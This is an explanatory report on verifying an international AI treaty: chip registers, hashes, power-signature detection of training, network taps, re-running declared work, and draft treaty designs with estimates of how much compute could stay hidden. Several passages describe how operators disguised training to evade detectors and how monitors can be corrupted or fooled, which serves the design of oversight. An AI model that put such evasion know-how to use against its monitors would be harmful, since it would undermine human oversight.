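The United States made this rule alone, but the rule creates some of the records a treaty would need. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to report their chip imports and power use. VOA (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China is outside the group, and its foreign ministry objected to closed blocs. A monitoring system that one side built to hold the other back may be hard to turn into one that both trust.

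### What still takes many chips

Running a model widely takes far more hardware than copying it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter takes 35 of them. A thief could therefore run a model of that size on five ordinary AI servers. One copy can answer many users at once, but a thousand copies working as full-time researchers would need 35,000 chips, so secretly using a model to speed up a country's whole AI programme would be a much larger operation than secretly possessing it.

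Building a leading model takes even more. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train one, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in total that year, and Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. He may have been too quick to blame suppliers when explaining himself to investors, and Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier anyway. But if 200,000 chips used as much electricity as H100s do with their cooling, they would draw about 280 megawatts, as much as some 230,000 American homes.

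China also can't easily replace the foreign chips that monitors might track. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, export controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of making chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

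Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a fixed hidden stock is a shrinking share of the total. But training a model of a given capability takes less computing power each year, so the same hidden chips can train a more capable model over time. The shrinking share is reassuring if a treaty is meant to keep a rival from pulling ahead. If it is meant to prevent an AI that could escape human control, a country's share of the world's chips is irrelevant, and the hidden stock becomes more dangerous as training methods improve.

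Baker and colleagues consider only how to verify projects that use thousands of chips over several months, because checking smaller projects would intrude on far more people.

### Checks that only software allows

Inspectors can check that two AI model files are identical without learning what they contain, which is hard to do with warheads. They compare the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints computed by a standard program. A common type is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A developer could give inspectors the hash of a model that had passed its safety tests, and the inspectors could later check that the model in use was the same one without having a copy.

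Hashes can also protect records. If each entry in a log of training work includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter or remove an old entry without invalidating every later one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that an inspection system could begin with audit trails of this general type, since building checks into the chips would take years.

These methods verify what a party has declared, but they reveal nothing about undeclared models or unlogged work. A party could pass off a banned model as a new one by changing a single weight, because its hash would no longer match the banned model's.

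Outsiders may sometimes be able to tell from a model's published weights what type of chip it was trained on. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says that a model's random starting weights depend on the type of chip that generated them, and that the pattern survives training. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes his conclusion that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their newest models on banned Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the test works only when a developer publishes the weights, and a developer who knew of it could generate the starting weights on another machine.

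### The comparison with cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is software that exploits a flaw in someone else's computers, and it is even easier to copy than an AI model. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published copies of the NSA's hacking tools, making them available to anyone. Within three months, North Korean hackers had used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russian military hackers had used the same tool in the NotPetya attack, which caused billions of dollars of damage.

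No state has accepted inspections of its cyber weapons. Governments don't agree on what counts as one, and security testers use much of the same code as attackers. Secrecy also matters more for cyber weapons than for most arms, because once the other side knows which flaw a weapon exploits, it can repair the flaw and the weapon stops working. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means even a brief inspection reveals too much. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their "dead zone" along with AI.

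States have instead made promises about behaviour. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The promise is voluntary, and attacks on power grids have continued. That year Barack Obama and Xi Jinping also agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security researchers then saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies, but the decline had begun in 2014, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

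This record may reflect a lack of shared interest as much as the difficulty of verification. Most powerful governments want cyber weapons and don't fear their own, so they have had little reason to solve the inspection problem. Fear of losing control of AI could give them a reason to solve it.

AI also differs from cyber weapons in that the largest projects need many thousands of chips, while a few skilled people with laptops can write a hacking tool. An inspector can count the chips in a building without making them useless, but an inspector who sees the software flaw a hacking tool relies on can make the tool useless. If a small team already has a copy of a capable model and is modifying it on a few servers, though, inspections would be about as hard to arrange as they are for hacking tools.

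## Laboratory tests of checking what AI chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a country's AI chips must still determine whether the chips are doing permitted or banned work, but governments are unlikely to let them read the software or data. In 2026, several research groups tested whether an outsider can recognise AI training without reading any data.

### Why training draws power differently

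A language model answers a question by passing it through the network's layers, a step called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an update, which applies those changes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, and a developer can't avoid the extra energy use without giving up the training.

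A chip's power use dips briefly during the update step of training, probably because the chip spends most of that step moving numbers in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip helps identify training more than any other signal does.

Chips that train one model together compute at the same time and then wait to exchange corrections, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at random times and the software keeps regrouping them.

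### Measuring a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The probe senses the magnetic field of the current, so it doesn't rely on the chip's software. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using 17 open-weight language models, and 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A program learned to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work. It sorted 97% of them correctly when tested on models it had not learned from. Guessing "training" every time would have been right 55% of the time.

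That is a strong result for a single recording, but a monitor that judged each five-second stretch separately with the same accuracy would make about 20 mistakes an hour. The language models were also small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

The program sorted almost as well when the researchers kept only one in every 256 measurements. This could make a probe easier for governments to accept, because a slower probe should reveal less. Other researchers have used very detailed power and magnetic measurements to reconstruct a network's design, and even its weights, so a state would have good reason to refuse a fast probe.

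Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect AI training using the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and a few other quantities once a second. They ran 1,404 trials on nine types of chip, from laptop chips to the largest data-centre models. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. When tested with undisguised work on a type of chip it had not learned from, it was still at least 99% accurate, so the pattern isn't specific to one product. However, all nine types were Nvidia's, and a treaty with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips.

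The built-in sensors cost nothing to use, but the operator's software reads them and could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections: a sensor reading that the operator can't alter, a signed channel to the inspectors, and a monitoring program that nobody can replace. Engineers have not yet built these protections into working chips. A probe on the cable avoids the problem, but someone has to install it and guard it.

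### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A program that learns to recognize AI training from examples may miss kinds that the examples don't include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the activities that an operator had declared (reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and had a detector flag anything that looked different.

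Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip. The detector judged overlapping five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches looked wrong. On the test day, he hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The detector found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so only the other 141 are evidence of fast detection.

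An alarm from this detector indicates that the chip is running undeclared work, which may not be AI training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. The detector therefore suits a treaty that requires operators to declare everything they run, but inspectors would still have to find out what caused each alarm.

The method depends on a recording of declared work that inspectors use as a reference. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that at once. But if an operator manages to run training while the inspectors make the recording, the detector can learn to accept training and raise no alarm, and the inspectors would not know it had failed.

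Kimpson compares this with a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors who check a warhead against a template must first be sure that the template is a real warhead. He recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and spread it over several days. In a rough trial, a detector using references from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also run known training on the chip occasionally to check that the detector flags it. This training has to resemble the hidden work they are worried about, because a corrupted detector sometimes caught ordinary training but missed the hidden kind.

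Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, about 1/17,000 as many as Kimi K3. A commercial data centre serves many models to a changing set of users, and the reference would have to include every kind of work the centre does. Kimpson didn't test how much longer the recording would then take.

### Opponents who disguise their training

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four different ways. They tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88%, depending on the model, under the fourth. Adding a test that looks for the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. They set that test so that none of their own honest recordings triggered it, and it may therefore raise more false alarms on new ones.

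Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same amount of training. A slower secret project gives the other parties more time to respond, and in Gan's model the time a breakout takes determines how often monitors need to check.

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise AI training and then retrained their detector on them. The retrained detector caught every disguise it had been trained on. In the last round, the attackers could study the detector, and it caught only 43–87% of the training hidden by methods it had not been trained on. But the detector caught at least 99.6% of the disguises that spread training over several chips, which is encouraging because a leading model can't be trained on one chip.

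In each study, one small team with a small budget acted as both attacker and defender. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to his detector. A government could build a copy of the inspectors' equipment and practise in private until it found something that worked. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a full checking system, acknowledges this but argues that a government cheating in secret has a harder task than an ordinary hacker, who can fail many times and try again. A government that wants to stay in a treaty faces consequences the first time it is caught. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect checks, all of which the government would have to get past every time it cheated.

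### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a data centre with 100,000 chips did the same, the inspectors would get

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

If each took ten minutes to look into, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

That rate rests on a single alarm, which happened while the chip was idle. Kimpson recorded less than half an hour of ordinary inference on the test day, so his data can't rule out a much higher rate on busy chips:

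| What the chip was doing | Hours recorded | False alarms | Hourly alarms across 100,000 chips at that rate | Hourly alarms at the 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (idle) | 8.35 | 1 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Declared inference | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | 630,000 |

The inspectors could pool alarms across chips, since a large training run would set off many at once. For example, they could divide the 100,000 chips into groups of 1,000 and investigate a group only when at least 15 of its chips raise an alarm in the same minute. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a group would average 1.9 false alarms a minute. If the chips raised false alarms independently, some group would reach 15 by chance about once in ten years. Training on all 1,000 chips in a group would set off nearly every one.

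Readings from real chips would not be independent, because a software update could change the power pattern of a whole building overnight. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle recordings one day and 9% the next, and a shift like that could affect thousands of chips at once. Pooling would also miss a secret project that used only a dozen chips, though that might be acceptable in a treaty aimed at the largest training runs.

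As in the formal models, a treaty that may collapse over false alarms is worth less to everyone. The draft on mutually trusted chips also warns that if inspectors get used to dismissing alarms as faults, a cheat can pass off a real violation as a malfunction. It proposes that the parties learn in advance what typical faults look like and agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or cheating. Kimpson makes a similar point by comparison with the IAEA, whose inspectors treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

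### Metering a whole building

A single meter on a building's power supply would raise far fewer false alarms than 100,000 separate probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for the once-a-second rhythm of training. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a sonar method for tracking a faint tone whose pitch changes.

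When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute observations, which would mean about three false alarms a day for a building. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough. The researchers tried eight disguises, and only the most extreme form of one worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small trials, the operator needed 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well with this disguise.

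All the power data in this study came from a computer simulation in which one job used 90% of the building's computing power. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting a smaller training run hidden in a busy data centre. The detector responds to the rhythm of power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computation took place, which is what a cap on FLOP requires. The same three researchers took up this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The difficulty is that operations don't all cost the same energy. The cost depends on the numbers involved, the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. A given electricity bill could therefore come from a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. In simplified form, the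 most computation an operator could hide, as a share of the chip's declared capacity, is

u × (c_max − c_min) ÷ c_hidden + s

Here u is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, c_max and c_min are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, and c_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use. The small term s allows for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. If declared work takes up half the chip, a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 0.5, then, ignoring s, the operator could hide work that takes up 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%, of the chip's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

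Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chip showed that, in the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because a chip runs low-precision operations faster than the declared kind.) In a trial, the researchers hid at least 41%. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and see the chip's settings, the worst case could fall to 5.9%. For 10,000 H100s running for a month, that would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Power meters are therefore much more useful to inspectors who can check the declared work in some other way.

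### Fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves

A secret training run is of little use if its result can't leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every data cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

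Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator sends it to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hashes and fits the declared work. The inspectors learn only the result. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable and sends both sides a copy, so the operator can see what the inspectors receive.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

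1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching the operator. Random checks are much weaker against a single small theft. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it, and inspectors would need about three million to reach 95%. The method works best against cheating that is continual or moves a lot of data, such as sending out a trillion-parameter model in ordinary-looking traffic.

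Cankaya and colleagues describe a design they have not built. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the equipment for a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the centre itself. Recording the traffic between the chips inside would be much harder, because there is far more of it. The design relies on guards to stop people from carrying data out on a drive or adding a hidden cable, and it doesn't address messages hidden in users' requests.

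### Re-running a sample of the work

Hashes show that an operator has not altered its records, but the records may have been false from the start. Inspectors can test the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work on machines they trust and comparing the results.

An exact comparison of outputs usually fails even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers, and adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. In one experiment, sending a language model the same request 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even with random choice turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having both sides use the same random numbers when the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). More than 98% of the tokens then matched. The checker measures how far the others differ and judges whether rounding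 could explain the difference.

In these tests, the method detected almost perfectly, from only 300 tokens, whether a provider had secretly swapped a model for a more compressed version. Small changes were harder to detect when the pool of honest machines included different types of chip. Checking an answer is often three to five times faster than writing it, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process it all at once. Re-running 1% of a data centre's answers would therefore take roughly 0.2–0.3% of its computing power.

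AI companies have their own reasons to want tools that check what AI chips are doing. A bug that made Anthropic's models worse went unnoticed for weeks, and some firms that host Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, served versions that behaved quite differently from the original. A treaty could therefore adopt equipment that companies had already tested for business reasons.

Training is harder to check in this way because a long run takes too much computation to repeat. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The operator saves hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. A checker picks blocks at random and re-runs them in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents other software can't read. If the numbers at the edges of neighbouring blocks agree, checking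 the blocks one by one amounts to checking the whole run. In tests on several open-weight models, the record-keeping slowed training only modestly.

Jin and colleagues designed their system for customers who suspect a cloud company of cutting corners, and they do not consider attacks on the enclave itself. Two rival governments could not ignore such attacks, since one of them might have built the chip. The draft on mutually trusted chips suggests that each side supply its own machine for the re-run and compare the answers.

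Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need to trust either machine. They let an operator prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a seven-billion-parameter model, so a 300-token answer would have taken about nine days. Researchers have since made proofs faster, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. The summary still describes many of the methods discussed there, including secure hardware and analogue sensors, as not ready for use at scale.

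Re-running the declared work shows that it took place as described, but not that the chips did nothing else. A power meter helps check for other work.

### Pilot systems

By late 2026 two small companies were trying to turn these methods into working equipment. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that such a system might check, such as that a group of chips is doing only inference, or that a company is using a model that has passed certain tests. It reports no results yet.

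Lucid Computing, a start-up, is installing its equipment on two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute that uses the servers for its own work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which the institute decides how to attack the system. Planned attacks include faking power readings and physically tampering with the servers. The company and the institute agreed before testing to publish the results whatever they are. Having the institute choose the attacks would remedy the main weakness of the laboratory studies, in which researchers attacked their own detectors. The project's description contains no test results.

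One of the project's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That error is small for 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 chips it could equal the work of 10,000 chips.

Lucid Computing also cites an assessment by Amodo, which found that nobody had begun hostile testing of systems that re-run work and that protecting the machines that do the re-running was behind schedule. Lucid Computing calls its own equipment "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody yet knows how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and much of the difficulty is in installing so many devices and checking that each is genuine. None of this equipment can detect work on chips that a government has never declared.

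## Designs for an inspection system and estimates of what it would miss

Besides checking known chips, inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory onwards and find the old ones. Governments would also need a plan for dealing with a cheater. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

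### From the chip factory to the penalty

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts only when all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. The system would work like this:

1. Inspectors monitor the factories that make AI chips, and any factory they can't monitor stops making them. They have few companies to watch. Besides TSMC, three firms make the fast memory that goes with the processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.
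2. Owners move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared site. Governments register these chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.
3. At each site, inspectors check what the chips are doing, using cameras, power meters and re-runs of declared work. If they can't rule out banned work, the owner must turn the chips off.
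4. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain a model that existed before the treaty. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.
5. Governments ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban also covers better AI chips and methods of training a model across scattered sites.
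6. To find hidden work, governments use satellites and spies, offer asylum to whistleblowers, and can call for a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.
7. A state that breaks the rules faces extra monitoring, the loss of its chips and sanctions. As a last resort, other states may sabotage or bomb its data centres.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that, including DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because training methods will improve before any treaty takes effect. People could keep using existing models.

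The inspection rules have a serious gap because a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every Executive Council member. China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council members vote to stop it.

The draft's timetable is also inconsistent. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the 16-chip limit, but an appendix on locating chips allows two years for groups of 16 to 100 chips.

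### What the other designs would check

Baker and colleagues do not propose a particular limit. They ask how inspectors could check any rule about the models, data and code in a large project. Inspectors would have to establish four things: that the owners' declarations are true, that the declared work obeys the rules, that the declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle establish all four:

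- security features inside the chips, which would sign a record of what the chips ran
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies

Governments could start on the last three layers with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security features inside the chips are the hardest to rely on, because engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

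A cheat will exploit whichever of the four points inspectors check least well. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching each of a false declaration, a banned activity and secret work at a declared site, but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site. The cheat will build an undeclared site, and the system will have a 30% chance of catching the violation.

Using several detection methods helps if they fail independently. Three methods that each have a 30% chance of finding a secret site would together find it with probability 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. But a government that employs only a few trusted and closely watched people could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all at once. Leading models have so far needed large teams (OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4), but Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a secret project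 needs.

Harack, Trager and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They deliberately assume that checking will be hard because developers can train large models across many small sites, training methods improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover. Even so, they think that after about five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on what data centres compute. Inspectors would need purpose-built equipment in the data centres and a separate computing centre that both sides had checked.

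Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) together, and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit. The paper discusses how to turn broad aims into checkable claims. It groups verification methods into three kinds, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and does not claim that they are ready.

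| Design | What it covers | What states could check now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training size, AI research, chip production and ownership | Enough to prevent superintelligence, if they accept inspectors on site and turn off chips they can't check | Controls built into chips, in two to five years |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Any rule on models, data or code in projects using thousands of chips for months | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip security, cable taps and sensors |
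| Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Five families of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI | Pooling resources, and sharing knowledge or chips if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Rules on data centres, within five years; AI weapons remain hard even then |
| Shih and colleagues (Safe AI Forum) | Safety commitments that China and the United States share | Varies by method | Research, testing and talks with governments and industry |

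MIRI and the Oxford group seem to disagree about whether a cap on training could work today, largely because they have different expectations of what states would accept. MIRI's draft calls for turning the chips off when the equipment isn't good enough. The equipment is still at the pilot stage, so governments would have to rely on human inspectors or shut down many data centres from the first day. The Oxford group looks for methods that would let secret work continue during inspections.

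### How much computing power could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, two of which include no method of finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, think a treaty would fail first at finding hidden chips. Inspectors who lose confidence in a declared data centre can cut its power, and governments that lose track of new chips can halt production at a handful of factories, but neither measure works against a data centre they don't know about.

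Epoch AI used open sources (building permits, company documents and satellite images) to find data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. But it looked only for very large data centres and had no inspectors or spies, so the 15% is a poor forecast of what governments working together would find.

Epoch AI did better at identifying the chips' owners, tracing 15.7 million chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the remainder. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips, each performing half of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a month, about 1,300 times MIRI's limit.

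A much smaller cluster would be enough to break that limit. Half of an H100's peak speed, or 5 × 10^14 operations a second, is a reasonable guess for actual training. For 16 chips, the largest group that MIRI would leave unregistered, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 ÷ (16 × 5 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

For 10,000 chips, the same calculation gives 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Scher and colleagues get half these times, two years and 1.2 days, because they assume developers use less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast.

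The other three proposals that ban training runs above a certain size set much higher limits than MIRI's. One sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP and two set it at 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit and MIRI's rough judgment of whether governments could find the cluster.

| Hidden chips | Could governments find them? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
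|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | Hard | 231 days | 6.3 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP looks far easier to enforce, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need years to exceed it. But a higher cap also lets every party openly train much more powerful models. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP were already dangerous, the higher cap would make the treaty easier to keep but would still allow such models.

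The 16-chip rule suits MIRI's limit on new models better than its limit on old ones. Sixteen chips would take four years to train a banned new model, but they could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on retraining an old one in under five months. An owner could therefore break the treaty without having enough chips to register. Owners could also pool their chips. A hundred groups of 16 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if they lost no time exchanging results. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together.

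### Why small data centres are hard to find

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and gives it all off as heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers they need are common only on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

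A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test of a computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images. It found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program did in this one public test.

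Electricity records have the same weakness. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though that estimate probably misses some, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every known site above 10 megawatts, but not every building that uses as much power as 100 AI chips, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much.

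A government can also hide a data centre underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hiding 100,000 would be difficult, because a site that size uses about as much electricity as a small city.

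Better training methods also shrink the cluster that inspectors need to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years, far too few for satellites to find reliably.

MIRI proposes banning the research that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Single discoveries can speed up this reduction. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while the rest of society prepares defences, and treat slowing the reduction as a costly option for buying time.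 The two views give a treaty different purposes. If MIRI is right that only decades of restraint will be enough, the treaty depends on a research ban, which is the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

### Protecting secrets at inspected sites

The chips inspectors want to check may also be handling customers' messages, the weights of a company's best model or military work. MIRI's draft protects these mainly through rules of conduct. Inspectors look at training code and data under supervision and may not remove storage devices. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That protects real secrets but also gives a cheating government an obvious place to hide a banned training run.

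The draft also requires the Technical Body to pass all its information, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This gives up the advantage of the neutral monitor in Coe and Vaynman's model, because each rival would see what the inspectors learned about the other. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on judging the evidence for themselves, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

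The RAND and Oxford designs rely more on computers that release only an answer. With a chip feature called confidential computing, two parties can put encrypted data into a program that both have read. The chip runs the program, releases the result and signs it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in safety tests with Anthropic. The chip is the weak point, as engineers and researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of such security features in 2024 alone.

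Baker and colleagues also propose a small "trusted cluster" for re-running declared work. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected country would control the room around them and limit how much information could leave. At a limit of, say, 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of notes describing a new training method, at about 24,000 bits, would take 24 seconds. The limit protects weights and large collections of customer data much better than it protects ideas. The inspected country could reduce the risk of ideas leaking by letting out only a yes-or-no answer, but then the inspectors couldn't investigate a suspicious result further.

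Making banned work impractical would also limit exposure, because inspectors would have less to look at. MIRI's draft would allow the Technical Body to restrict how fast chips exchange data. A server rack that answers users' questions may send only a few megabytes a second. At ten megabytes a second, sending one set of training updates for a trillion-parameter model takes about 28 hours. Even DiLoCo, a training method with 83 minutes of work between exchanges, would run about 20 times slower. If engineers could compress the updates a hundredfold, however, each exchange would take 17 minutes and the slowdown would almost disappear.

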